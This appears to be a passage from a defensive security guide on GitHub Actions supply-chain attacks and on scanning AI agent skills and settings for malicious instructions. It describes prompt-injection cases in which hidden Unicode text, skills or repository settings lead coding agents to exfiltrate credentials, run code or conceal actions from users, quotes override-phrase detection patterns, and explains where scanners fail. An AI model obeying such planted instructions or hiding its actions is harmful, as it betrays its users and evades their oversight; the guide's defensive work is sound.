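Hackerbot-claw stole awesome-go's token through a quality check. The workflow used `pull_request_target`, checked out the contributor's version of the repository and ran a Go program from `.github/scripts/check-quality/`, so the contributor could change the program's source code. Hackerbot-claw added an `init` function, which Go runs automatically before `main`. The function sent the job's token to an outside server, and then the genuine checks ran.

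Sharma found six attempts over 18 hours. The first four failed because of problems fetching the code. In the fifth and sixth, the theft took place during the quality-check step, which the job log recorded as successful. In the fifth, that step took 5 minutes and 37 seconds, far too long for such a check. The stolen token could push commits and merge pull requests, but Sharma describes the repository as intact. GitHub's job tokens expire when the job ends, so an attacker has little time to use one.

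Trivy's workflow compared versions of the program's interface. It also used `pull_request_target` and ran files from the fork, including a local action that installs Go. Hackerbot-claw put its command into that action and gave the branch a name that sounded like a routine bug fix. The job ran at 03:28 UTC on 28 February 2026, and the "Set up Go" step took more than five minutes.

This job held a personal access token, a credential that acts with a user account's permissions and works until it expires or somebody revokes it. Nineteen minutes after the run, the attacker used it to push a commit to the repository without a pull request. Strict branch rules could have blocked that push, but they don't cover what the attacker did next. Sharma, citing the disclosure by Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, reports that the attacker renamed the repository, made it private and put an empty one in its place.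 The attacker also deleted every release from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and published a suspicious file as part of Trivy's VS Code extension on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor add-ons.

Aqua removed the workflow and the suspicious file, revoked the token used to publish the extension release, and republished the latest version. It said people who had installed Trivy through container images or package managers should not be affected.

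Both projects made the same mistake in their workflows, but Trivy lost far more because its job held a long-lived credential with broad permissions. Running the comparison under `pull_request` with no credential would have been safer.

### Text that becomes a command

An attacker can also take over a job that never runs the fork's files if the workflow inserts text from the pull request into a shell script. GitHub fills in `${{ ... }}` expressions before the shell starts, so the shell receives the attacker's text as part of the script and executes any shell syntax in it, as it did with the file name at Datadog.

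The remedy is to put the text into an environment variable first:

```yaml
# Unsafe: GitHub pastes the title into the script
- run: echo "Scanning ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"

# Safe: the script is fixed, and the shell reads the title as a value
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
  run: echo "Scanning $TITLE"
```

In the second version, the shell parses the script before it looks up `TITLE`, so it prints any commands in the title as plain text. The quotation marks around `$TITLE` should stay, because without them the shell splits the text at spaces and expands wildcards. The variable no longer prevents injection if the script passes its value to something that executes text, such as `eval` or a second shell.

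Searching the workflows for `github.event` can miss unsafe lines. In the Microsoft repository that hackerbot-claw attacked, one step saved the branch name as its output, and a later step used an unprotected expression to write that output to a file. The line in the later step didn't mention the pull request. Hackerbot-claw put its command in the branch name, and its proposed change was a single character in a settings file.

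Datadog's fix after the file-name attack on datadog-iac-scanner is a good model. The maintainers moved the expressions into environment variables, restricted the comment command to members and owners, and gave eight workflow files read-only permissions. In a second change, they stopped a Python script from following file paths outside its intended folder. The read-only permissions would have limited the damage even if the maintainers had missed an expression.

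A later campaign showed how easily an attacker can look for this mistake. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's report of 29 October 2026 on findings from the security firm Radware. Somebody had posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. Each post had a shell command inside an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display. The command could run only where a workflow pasted the post's text into shell code. Radware found evidence of this in two cases and couldn't tell whether the attacker had altered any code. That is a low success rate, but the posts took very little effort to make, and an outsider can't always see whether a command ran.

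CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, can look for such expressions automatically and is free for public repositories. In *GitHub Actions workflow security analysis with CodeQL is now generally available*, GitHub (2025) says that it detects script injection and missing permission settings, among other problems. During the preview, CodeQL reported more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in about 158,000 repositories, or about five per repository. GitHub doesn't say how many an attacker could have exploited.

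### A scan that only reads

Unlike a test suite, a scanner of agent components never needs to run the proposed code. The workflow below scans the code without running it, and fills in the `scan` job from the previous section. That section's `component-scan-result` job should follow it unchanged. The expression in that job's script is safe because GitHub sets its value to one of a few fixed words. The capitalised placeholders and the scanner's name need replacing.

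```yaml
name: component-scan
on:
  pull_request:            # no secrets and a read-only token for forks
  merge_group:

permissions: {}            # no permissions unless a job asks for them

jobs:
  scan:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest # a fresh machine that GitHub discards afterwards
    timeout-minutes: 10
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      # The scanner and its rules, from a repository the contributor can't edit
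      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_SHA
        with:
          repository: example-org/component-scanner
          ref: FULL_COMMIT_SHA
          path: trusted
          persist-credentials: false

      # The proposed files, in a separate folder
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_SHA
        with:
          path: proposed
          persist-credentials: false

      # Read the proposed files. Never build, install or run them.
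      - run: python3 trusted/scan.py --rules trusted/rules --input proposed
```

1. Start the scan with `pull_request`. A team may be tempted to use `pull_request_target` so that contributors can't edit the workflow. That can be safe while the job only reads files, but a colleague who later adds one line to install a package would turn it into a pwn request.

2. Give the job a token that can only read, and no secrets. The line `permissions: {}` removes every permission at the top of the file, and the scan job then asks for read access to the code. The setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the checkout action from leaving the token on disk for later git commands.

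3. Use a machine that GitHub provides and discards. If a company runs the job on its own server, code from one pull request may leave something behind for the next job, or reach other machines on the company's network.

4. Take the scanner and its rules from a trusted repository at a fixed commit. If the rules are in the project itself, a pull request can add an exception for its own malicious file. The scanner's repository has to be public here, because the job's token can't read another private one and adding a second token would put a credential back into the job.

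5. Treat the proposed files as data. The scanner must ignore any configuration file it finds in `proposed`, since many tools load settings or plugins from the folder they examine. It also shouldn't follow symbolic links, which can point to files elsewhere on the runner. It should escape the text it prints, because GitHub interprets some lines of a job's output as instructions to the runner.

6. Post results from somewhere else. Many projects can skip this, because the pull request already shows whether the check passed and links to the log.

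A second workflow can post a comment on the pull request. It starts through `workflow_run` when the scan has finished, its file comes from the default branch, and it has permission to comment but not to change code. It should not check out anything from the fork. It should take the result and the commit from GitHub's record of the run, because the contributor could have edited the scan workflow to write anything into a report file. If it quotes the report, it has to treat the quoted text as something that may be hostile, just like a pull request title.

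Pinning an action to its full commit SHA, which identifies one exact version, protects against the kind of attack that hit `issues-helper` and `maintain-one-comment` in May 2026. These actions manage issues and comments, so a team might well use one to post scan results. The attacker moved all the version tags of the first and 15 tags of the second to malicious code. Any workflow that referred to either action by tag loaded the new code on its next run. StepSecurity told The Hacker News that only workflows pinned to a known-good full SHA were unaffected.

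GitHub disabled both actions on 18 May, but they became available again on 16 September with the malicious code still in place, according to SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks*. Workflows that used the tags could then run the code again without any change to their own files.

An action pinned to a commit SHA doesn't receive security fixes until somebody updates the pin. It may also load other actions by tag, which the pin doesn't cover. Reviewers should confirm that any new SHA in a pull request belongs to the project's own history, because GitHub can find a commit under a project's name even if it exists only in an attacker's fork.

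### Limiting the loss if a job is compromised

Most repositories have other workflows that do need credentials, for example to publish releases. A project can limit what an attacker gains from those.

The first measure is to move credentials from the general secret store into environments. A GitHub environment is a named set of secrets with rules about which branches may use it. If the publishing key is in an environment that only the main branch can use, a workflow on any other branch can't read the key.

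Limiting an environment to main keeps its secrets from workflows on other branches, which can still read ordinary repository secrets. A November 2026 campaign that the security firm Aikido calls wfx-loot shows why this helps. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes Aikido's finding that an attacker with 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories to test for write access. The attacker then planted a credential-stealing script, in some cases through a new workflow on a temporary branch. The script ran and sent out credentials in at least 1,835 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

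The attacker also forged passing status checks to get past branch protection. Where main required only a passing check, the malicious workflow could reach main and use its environment. The protection therefore depends on the approval rules too. An environment can require a person to approve each job that uses it, which suits releases.

Limiting an environment to the default branch doesn't protect its secrets from `pull_request_target` jobs. Since December 2025, GitHub has compared the limit with the reference on which the job runs, which is the default branch for `pull_request_target`. If such a job uses the environment and runs code from an attacker's fork, the attacker gets the secrets. A `pull_request` job runs on a temporary reference named after the pull request, so the limit blocks it. GitHub tells teams whose pull request jobs have lost access that they can add these temporary references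 to the permitted list, but they shouldn't do this for an environment that holds release credentials.

Identity federation can remove many stored secrets. The job requests a signed statement from GitHub identifying its repository, branch and workflow. A cloud provider or package registry checks the statement against a policy and issues a short-lived credential. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub says that removing long-lived credentials from CI does more than anything else to disrupt these attacks. Trivy's stolen token would have been much less useful to the attacker if it had expired within an hour.

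Short-lived credentials still leave a job exposed while it runs. Wfx-loot exchanged stolen tokens for cloud sessions, then used those sessions to create long-lived AWS keys. It also changed an AWS policy to accept any AWS account and added trusted identities in Azure that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in. Replacing every secret doesn't undo the last two changes, so whoever cleans up has to find and reverse them separately. To make such changes harder, the cloud policy should name the exact repository and branch or environment, and the role it grants shouldn't be able to create credentials or edit trust settings. A scan job shouldn't have permission to request a signed statement.

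The last measure limits where a job can send data. GitHub's own machines allow all outbound connections, so the token stolen from awesome-go could go straight to the attacker's server. A firewall that permits only the addresses a job needs would have blocked that connection. Sharma says StepSecurity's own tool would have stopped the campaign's connections this way, which is plausible.

In most jobs, a firewall can't block GitHub itself, so an attacker can send stolen credentials out through it. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan got AI agents on GitHub to leak credentials through comments and an ordinary git push. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent was running during the push and allowed it. The scan job above is at little risk from this route because its token can't write to GitHub and the job holds no other credentials.

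### Which of GitHub's 2026 changes have arrived

In March 2026, GitHub published *What's coming to our GitHub Actions 2026 security roadmap*, with target dates for several new protections. GitHub has since shipped some of these, along with other protections that weren't on the roadmap.

| Change | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The checkout action refuses fork code in privileged workflows | Shipped, from 18 June |
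| Untrusted triggers can read the shared cache but not change it | Shipped in June |
| GitHub holds suspicious workflow runs for approval | Shipped |
| Workflow execution protections | Shipped, after a preview that began on 18 June |
| Outbound firewall | Technical preview, which only logs traffic |
| Scoped secrets | Announced |
| Lock file for actions | Announced |

The checkout change matters most for small projects because they get it without configuring anything. Version 7 of the checkout action fails if a workflow started by `pull_request_target` tries to fetch a fork's proposed code. The same rule applies to `workflow_run` when a pull request triggered the first workflow. GitHub later extended the change to older versions. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, workflows that use a tag such as `v4`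 received it automatically, those pinned to a SHA or an exact version have to upgrade, and version 1 doesn't get it. A workflow can opt out with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` input, so reviewers who see it in a pull request should ask why the job needs it.

Of hackerbot-claw's seven targets, the new checkout would have blocked the workflows at awesome-go and ambient-code, and probably the one at Trivy. It would not have helped akri, because a comment started that workflow and GitHub hasn't extended the rule to comments. It also would not have helped Microsoft, Datadog or RustPython, where the command was in a branch name or file name. The rule doesn't apply when a script fetches the fork's code with git directly.

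Workflow execution protections cover some of those gaps. An administrator lists who may trigger workflows and which events may start them, and GitHub checks the list before each run. A project can forbid `pull_request_target` everywhere, or stop strangers from starting workflows through comments. The feature works for enterprises, organisations and single repositories, and an evaluation mode shows what a rule would have blocked. GitHub now lists the feature as generally available in its Actions announcements, although some older pages still label it a preview.

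In *Control who and what triggers GitHub Actions workflows*, GitHub (2026) says that these protections close the gap that let an attacker with repository access edit a workflow file and run it. That claim is too strong for stolen accounts, because anyone with the token of a maintainer who may trigger workflows on a push can trigger them too. The automatic hold on suspicious runs is meant for that case. GitHub introduced it for public repositories before the wfx-loot campaign began, but the campaign still ran its script in more than 1,800 repositories.

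The cache change blocks a less obvious attack. Workflows save downloaded packages and build results in a cache that later jobs reuse, so an attacker who controlled a harmless job could put a malicious file there and wait for the release job to load it. A newer setting, `cache-mode`, lets a project further limit each job's access to the cache. The scan job above doesn't use a cache.

Scoped secrets would tie a credential to a particular branch, environment or workflow file, so that a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive it. GitHub planned a public preview between June and September 2026, but its summer list of shipped changes and later Actions announcements don't include one. Until scoped secrets arrive, environments are the closest substitute. GitHub also plans to stop people with ordinary write access from managing secrets. The lock file it has announced would record the exact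 commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions that other actions load, which manual pinning misses.

The firewall is the least finished. GitHub plans to run it outside the job's machine, where an attacker with full control of the job couldn't switch it off. So far it only records connections, so a team can use it to learn which addresses its jobs contact but needs another tool to restrict them. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) describes another GitHub firewall, announced in October 2026, which checks npm packages before installation but doesn't stop a job from sending out a token.

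## Which malicious instructions a scanner can recognise

The scan job in the previous section runs `scan.py` over the proposed agent components, and someone has to decide what it searches for. A few lines of code can find an invisible character with near certainty, but no program can tell from the text alone whether "back up each finished file to the central server" is a company rule or an attempt to steal data. Most malicious instructions fall between these extremes, and a useful scanner combines several methods because each finds different traces.

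### What malicious skills contain

The best evidence on what attackers write comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a field study of 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two public registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. The researchers defined 14 patterns of suspicious behaviour and searched every `SKILL.md` file and script for them with regular expressions (formulas for matching text). A language model, GPT-5.2, also read the `SKILL.md` files for the patterns that depend on meaning. This step flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

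A flagged skill may be harmless, since a program that reads an access token may need it. The researchers therefore ran all 4,287 flagged skills in isolated containers for up to 60 seconds each, with fake credentials planted inside, and recorded network and file activity. In 762 cases they saw at least one warning sign, such as a fake key being sent to an outside server. Two of the researchers then independently compared what each of these skills did with what its documentation promised. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. This left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection, and the registries have since removed all of them.

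The 157 skills contained 632 instances of the patterns, about four each:

| Pattern | Instances |
|---|---|
| Downloading and running outside code | 159 |
| Steering the agent's decisions | 119 |
| Collecting credentials from environment variables | 112 |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 |
| Overriding other instructions | 39 |
| Leaking the agent's context or other data | 35 |
| Reading credential files | 17 |
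| Hidden instructions | 16 |
| Disguised code | 15 |
| Searching the disk for keys and settings | 13 |
| Raising privileges | 12 |
| Running arbitrary system commands | 5 |
| Asking for excessive permissions | 4 |
| Scanning the network | 0 |

One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a template, each imitating a different brand, and those 85 account for 370 of the instances. The table therefore describes that one campaign at least as much as attackers in general. It also covers skills published for others to install, and someone attacking through a pull request may write differently.

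The 157 confirmed malicious skills are well supported as a minimum, but the total is uncertain. The authors re-examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that they hadn't confirmed, and classed 93.2% of them as dormant malware that the 60-second run hadn't triggered. If that rate holds for the rest, about 3,850 more skills are malicious, some 25 times the confirmed number. But this is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the 605 skills that showed warning signs and then failed the review were harmless tools. Other registries have had larger outbreaks. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) cites an analysis that documented 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub from a single campaign, ClawHavoc.

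Liu and colleagues found 532 of the 632 instances in `SKILL.md` files and conclude that detection has to work on natural language. This is only partly right, because a `SKILL.md` file can also contain commands. Only 100 instances were outside those files, so at least 59 of the 159 download-and-run instances were inside them. Simple rules can find such commands if the scanner also applies its code rules to Markdown.

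### Invisible and direction-changing characters

Unicode includes characters that take up no space on the screen and others that change the direction in which text appears. An attacker can write a whole instruction in invisible characters, so that a reviewer sees an ordinary sentence while the model also receives the hidden text.

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, demonstrated this for Pillar Security, which named the attack the "Rules File Backdoor". A Cursor rule file appeared to give advice on writing HTML but also held an instruction in invisible characters. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page, the page loaded a script from an outside site, and the agent's reply didn't mention the script. The hidden text described the script as a security requirement and included an order not to mention it. The researchers showed the same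 attack on GitHub Copilot and found that GitHub's pull request view didn't show the characters either. Pillar sells AI security and reports no success rate, so the demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often.

Cursor told Pillar in March 2025 that the risk was the user's responsibility, and GitHub replied that users must review what Copilot suggests. On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a warning on its site for files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises reviewers to open such a file in an editor that displays the characters and to check that they are necessary. The warning doesn't block a merge, so the required scan should also check for hidden Unicode text.

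Hidden text is easy for a program to find because it needs so many unusual characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tested whether models decode such text with and without hints, used two encodings. One turns each letter into eight zero-width characters, so a twelve-character instruction adds 96 of them to a line. The other uses one invisible "tag" character per letter. A scanner doesn't need to know the encoding, or whether a model would obey the text. It can reject the characters themselves:

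```python
import pathlib
import sys
import unicodedata

def hidden(ch):
    formatting = unicodedata.category(ch) == "Cf"
    selector = ("\ufe00" <= ch <= "\ufe0f"
                or "\U000e0100" <= ch <= "\U000e01ef")
    return formatting or selector

found = False
for name in sys.argv[1:]:
    text = pathlib.Path(name).read_text(encoding="utf-8")
    for number, line in enumerate(text.split("\n"), start=1):
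        for ch in line:
            if hidden(ch):
                print(f"{name!r}, line {number}: U+{ord(ch):04X}")
                found = True

sys.exit(1 if found else 0)
```

`Cf` is Unicode's category for formatting characters, which includes zero-width, direction-changing and tag characters. The `selector` test also catches variation selectors, which are invisible too but belong to another category. If a file isn't valid text, the program crashes and the check correctly fails. The program follows symbolic links, so the calling script should pass it only regular files.

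Some of these characters have legitimate uses. Persian and several Indian languages need zero-width characters, Arabic and Hebrew texts may contain direction marks, and many emoji include a joiner or a variation selector. A project whose agent components are in English can ban all of these characters, though this also rules out those emoji. Other projects can allow particular characters in particular files, but should still reject long runs of them.

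HTML comments hide text less thoroughly, because GitHub leaves them out of the formatted Markdown page but shows them in the raw file and the diff. A scanner should apply all its other rules to comments and to any invisible text it can decode.

### Hooks and settings that act when a project opens

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker use a repository's settings against whoever opened it. Donenfeld and Vanunu work at the security firm Check Point, which reported the flaws to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

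The first test used a hook that opened the calculator when a Claude Code session started. Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder, in words suggesting it would ask permission before running anything. Once the user agreed, the calculator opened without another prompt. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Anthropic responded by making the warning clearer. Wiz's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) lists versions before 1.0.87 as affected. Hooks still run once the user has agreed.

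Next they found that `.claude/settings.json` could approve tool servers in advance. Claude Code then ran a server's start command before the user could answer the trust dialog. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this flaw as CVE-2025-59536. The entry, MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), rates its severity 8.7 out of 10 and lists 1.0.111 as the corrected version. Since the fix, Claude Code waits for the user's approval even if the repository's settings already approve the server.

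An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-21852 to steal a user's API key without running any command. The variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model, and a repository could set it to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust prompt. An attacker with the key could run up charges and read, replace or delete files that the user's colleagues kept in the same online workspace. *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected. Claude Code now makes no requests until the user accepts the prompt.

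Researchers have since found other ways around the prompt, and Anthropic has fixed these too:

| What the repository contained | Effect | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for Yarn, a JavaScript package manager | Ran code before the trust dialog | Sent out by automatic update |
| A default permission mode of `bypassPermissions` | Skipped the trust dialog | 2.1.53 |
| A git file pointing to a folder the user already trusted | Skipped the dialog and ran hooks | 2.1.84 |

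The details are in GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) respectively. Like the trust prompt, these fixes do little once a team has trusted its own repository, so a merged change to `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` would presumably still take effect. Attackers already use this idea. Liu and colleagues found a skill that sent all of Claude's requests through an outside server.

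A scanner can check settings files strictly because they have a fixed structure. It should parse the file instead of searching its text, because JSON allows several spellings of the same name, and then compare every setting's name and value with the project's list of approved settings. Anything that isn't on the list fails, even a setting that didn't exist when the team wrote the list. A list of forbidden settings would have missed each of the flaws above until somebody publicly disclosed it.

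For a hook, the list should hold the exact command and a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of any script it runs, so that the check also fails if someone edits the script. For a tool server, it should hold the start command or the address. The check also has to cover other tools' settings, because in the Yarn flaw, Claude Code ran code in Yarn's settings when it merely checked Yarn's version number.

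This method finds nearly every change to a setting it covers, including legitimate ones. If a colleague adds a hook that formats code, the check will fail until somebody updates the list. That extra work is reasonable for files that change a few times a year.

### Requests for wider permissions

A component can also include instructions that would give the agent more freedom than the task needs. The `bypassPermissions` setting is the most direct example, and a skill's `allowed-tools` field is a common one. Three skills in the field study used a Claude Code option that turns off its permission checks. These settings appear in a small number of named fields and options, so a scanner can detect them well by checking against a list of allowed values. In scripts and prose, rules can search for commands such as `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights.

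Excessive permissions are harder to recognise. Network access is necessary for a skill that publishes releases but not for one that corrects spelling, so the scanner has to compare each request with the skill's stated purpose. A project can avoid most of these judgements by limiting each skill's permissions in advance and treating any increase as a finding.

Liu and colleagues counted only 16 instances of excessive permissions or raised privileges. They explain that a skill normally runs with all the user's rights, so its author has little reason to ask for more. An attacker has more reason to request extra permissions in a repository whose team restricts its agents.

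### Commands that download and run code

The most common pattern in the study was a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. The reviewer sees one short line, while the harmful code stays on the attacker's server, where the attacker can change it after the merge.

A pattern rule finds malicious instructions by their form, such as a download command whose output goes straight into a shell. Many legitimate installation guides contain the same command, so the rule would constantly raise false alarms if it covered the whole repository. It works better on agent components alone, where a project can forbid such commands and ask contributors to either add the program to the repository or download a fixed version and check its hash.

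Pattern rules only match text, not what the code does. In a study of false alarms from Cisco's Skill Scanner, Liu and colleagues found that it had flagged a harmless Python function for compiling search patterns as code injection because the function's name contains `compile`. It had also flagged routine Docker clean-up commands as destructive and a line that only imports a networking library as data theft. Matching text also makes rules miss malicious commands, because the same command can be written in many ways. A scanner that parses scripts and examines the actual function calls avoids some errors of both kinds.

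Attackers can also disguise code by encoding it and having the script decode and run it, as fifteen of the malicious skills did. A text search may miss the encoded command, but the step that decodes and runs it is visible. That step has few legitimate uses in an agent component, so it should have its own scanner rule.

A scanner can recognise copied instructions most easily. All 85 skills from the dominant publisher shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that credentials are never transmitted. A rule matching those lines would have caught all of them with very little effort, though it wouldn't help against other publishers.

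### Reading credentials and sending them out

Many harmless scripts read credentials or send data over a network, but a component that does both is more suspicious. In the field study, 101 of the 157 malicious skills collected credentials from the environment, and 58 of those (57%) also sent data to an outside server. Of the other 56 malicious skills, 21 (38%) sent data to an outside server. The study doesn't include the same figures for harmless skills, so it doesn't show how well the combination separates malicious skills from harmless ones.

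Data tracing checks whether the two actions are connected:

1. The scanner marks each place where a script reads something sensitive, such as an environment variable, an `.env` file or an SSH key.
2. It follows the value through the script as the code renames it, puts it into a longer text or passes it to a function.
3. It reports a finding if the value reaches a step that sends data out, such as a web request or a git push.

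A script that reads a password to open a local database and also downloads a public file would trigger two pattern rules, but tracing would find no connection between the password and the download. Tracing alone can't tell theft from normal use, because a legitimate deployment script also has to send a credential to the service that issued it. A list of approved destinations settles most such cases. The scanner may also lose track of a value when one script starts another program, or when the agent itself carries the value from one step to the next.

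Secret scanning is a different check that searches files for credentials, mostly by matching the known formats of keys and tokens, so that the owner can revoke a leaked key. It would pass the invented paragraph in `AGENTS.md` from the first section, which told agents to send their environment settings to a stranger, because that paragraph contains no credential. Arealistic use is catching a real key that a developer committed by accident, which is dangerous but not malicious.

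The two checks overlap a little. In the field study, 104 of the 157 malicious skills contained sensitive data such as email addresses and passwords. One included an `.mcp.json` file with working credentials for the attacker's workspace, so anyone who installed the skill would connect to that workspace. A secret scanner might have flagged that file, but it will also flag the made-up keys that developers put in tests and examples. Skill Scanner raised false alarms on these keys too. A project needs both checks, and a clean secret scan is no evidence that a component won't steal credentials.

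### An act split between instructions and a script

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a presentation-editing skill whose `SKILL.md` tells the agent to save the finished presentation and then run a bundled script, `file_backup.py`, on it. The script uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed outside server. A scanner has to read both files to work out that the skill sends every presentation to that server, because `SKILL.md` mentions only a backup and the script doesn't show which files it will receive. Flagging every script that uploads something would also flag many legitimate skills.

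Liu and colleagues report what appears to be the same skill, a copy of a legitimate one with three added lines, or 0.6% of the file. They present it as a real attack, but it may be a researcher's test, because it is named "Full Upload Injected PPTX" in their data. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) also describes experiments that add a very similar backup instruction to a presentation skill. Either way, a reviewer could easily miss three such lines among nearly 500.

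An attacker can also split the theft across several files. In an example from *MalSkills* (2026), the instructions call for a diagnostic bundle to solve a connection problem, and a reader can recognise the theft only by reading them together with a configuration file and the code. Reading credentials and uploading a report both seem normal in troubleshooting, so a model that judges the files by their wording may accept them.

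A scanner therefore has to examine the whole component:

1. Collect every file that the component includes, imports or runs, whether or not the pull request changes it.
2. For each script, list what it reads, what it changes and where it sends data.
3. Find out from the instructions and hooks when each script runs and which files the agent gives it.
4. Join the two lists, so that each kind of data has a source and a destination.
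5. Compare the result with what the component's description promises.

Reading unchanged files matters because an attacker can add the upload script in one pull request and the line that runs it in another. A scanner that reads only the diff never checks the two together. A scanner that reads only one type of file can also miss part of an attack. *SkillScreen* (2026), for instance, presents a detector that scores only the Markdown and leaves behaviour found only in bundled code to other tools.

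According to Liu and colleagues, the last step, comparing a skill's behaviour with its description, is the most productive check. They found capabilities that the documentation didn't mention in 115 of the 157 malicious skills, nearly half of which were network addresses. However, two people made that comparison using records of what each skill did when it ran. A scanner that only reads files has less information, and the study doesn't report how many harmless skills are also badly documented.

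A scanner that examines components one at a time can still miss a harmful combination. *Scan Before You Install* notes that one skill may read files and another may send messages, both written in good faith. It adds that hostile text in a document could lead the agent to use them together. A merge check can list these abilities for the whole repository, but it can't cover every document an agent will read.

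### Orders to ignore instructions or hide an action

Some malicious instructions tell the model to ignore its other instructions or hide something from the user. One email skill in the field study told the agent to copy every message to an attacker's address without asking or telling the user. A Slack skill barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Another skill was disguised as a safety aid that makes AI truthful, and included a claim that nobody could bypass its rules.

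Pattern rules find stock phrases. One of the study's rules searched for "ignore" or "disregard" followed by words such as "previous" or "safety". Another searched for "always", "never" or "must" followed by a verb such as "run". That rule would also match an ordinary line in an instruction file, such as "always run the tests before you commit". Rules about concealment are more useful, because legitimate instruction files seldom contain orders to hide what the agent did. But an attacker can reword an instruction so that no rule matches it.

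A scanner can use a language model to catch reworded instructions by giving it the file and asking specific questions about it. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each `SKILL.md` overrode instructions, hid any or pushed the agent towards unsafe actions, and had it cite its evidence. A model can recognise that "leave this step out of your summary" is an order to conceal something, even though it contains none of the usual warning words. Narrow questions and quoted evidence also let a person check the answer quickly. However, a model's answers are less predictable than a rule's, and the file may contain text meant to mislead the model.

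The scanner has to read the header of a skill as carefully as the body. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that nothing forces the description at the top of `SKILL.md` to match the instructions below it. The model sees the description from the start, so a malicious instruction there can affect the model even if nobody ever uses the skill, which may make the header more dangerous than the body.

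### Plausible guidance that is harmful only in context

Malicious instructions are hardest for a scanner to recognise when they would be legitimate in another setting. The backup instruction is an example, because many companies want copies of finished documents on a central server.

To test this problem, Schmotz and colleagues took 23 skills, wrote 30 obviously harmful instructions and 41 that depend on context, and combined them with tasks to make 202 test cases for agents such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. For each instruction that depends on context, they wrote two company policies. One approves the action, for example by naming the central server as an authorised backup, so the agent should obey the instruction. The other forbids sending files to unapproved destinations, so the agent should refuse.

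The skill's text is identical in both cases, so a scanner that reads only the skill will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them, however good its model is. Many defences against prompt injection don't help either, because they look for instructions in places that should contain only data, and a skill consists entirely of instructions. A team also can't rely on the agent to notice harmful instructions. Across the test, they succeeded in up to 80% of cases with some of the leading models of early 2026.

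A scanner can handle part of this class if it is given the missing context. If a project lists the places its agents may send files, the scanner can check the address in the backup instruction against that list. The list belongs with the scanner's other rules, outside the project's repository. A model can also judge guidance better if the scanner gives it the project's security policy along with the file.

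Malicious guidance is still hard to recognise when it doesn't contain an address. Karliner mentions rules that lead an agent to choose weak encryption or leave out some checks on user input. Either rule could be legitimate, for instance in a project that has to support old equipment. A scanner can report that a rule weakens a protection, but only somebody who knows the project can judge whether the rule is justified.

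### Methods and expected reliability

The last column is a judgement based on how each method works. Researchers have begun to measure such limits. For example, *SkillsMetric* (2026) tests static analysis, which examines files without running them, on 266 adversarial samples of 16 attack types.

| Class | Visible trace | Method | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible or direction-changing characters | Unusual character codes | Character check | Very high; false alarms mainly from emoji and some languages |
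| Hooks and settings that act when a project opens | A new or changed setting, command or address | List of allowed values, with hashes of scripts | High for the files it covers; also stops honest changes |
| Requests for wider permissions | Permission fields, options that disable checks, administrator commands | List of allowed values; pattern rules for scripts and prose | High in settings, moderate elsewhere |
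| Commands that download and run code | A download that leads straight to execution, or code that decodes and runs text | Pattern rules, better with parsing | High for common forms, lower for unusual or disguised ones |
| Reading credentials and sending them out | A sensitive read connected to a network call | Data tracing across the whole component, with a list of approved destinations | Moderate to high within one script, lower when the agent carries the data |
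| Orders to ignore instructions or hide an action | Phrases about overriding rules or not telling the user | Pattern rules and model-based reading | High for stock phrases, moderate for reworded ones |
| Plausible guidance that is harmful only in context | Often none in the text itself | Model-based reading with the project's policy, then a person's decision | Low from the text alone; better if the policy names allowed destinations |

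## Using a language model to review the change

A model reviewer is a language model that reads a pull request and returns a comment or a verdict. Like the model-based scanning in the previous section, it can compare an instruction with the component's stated purpose, and so detect a harmful instruction even if it contains no suspicious word or address.

A language model also doesn't get tired, as human reviewers do. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and built a model reviewer partly because of reviewer fatigue.

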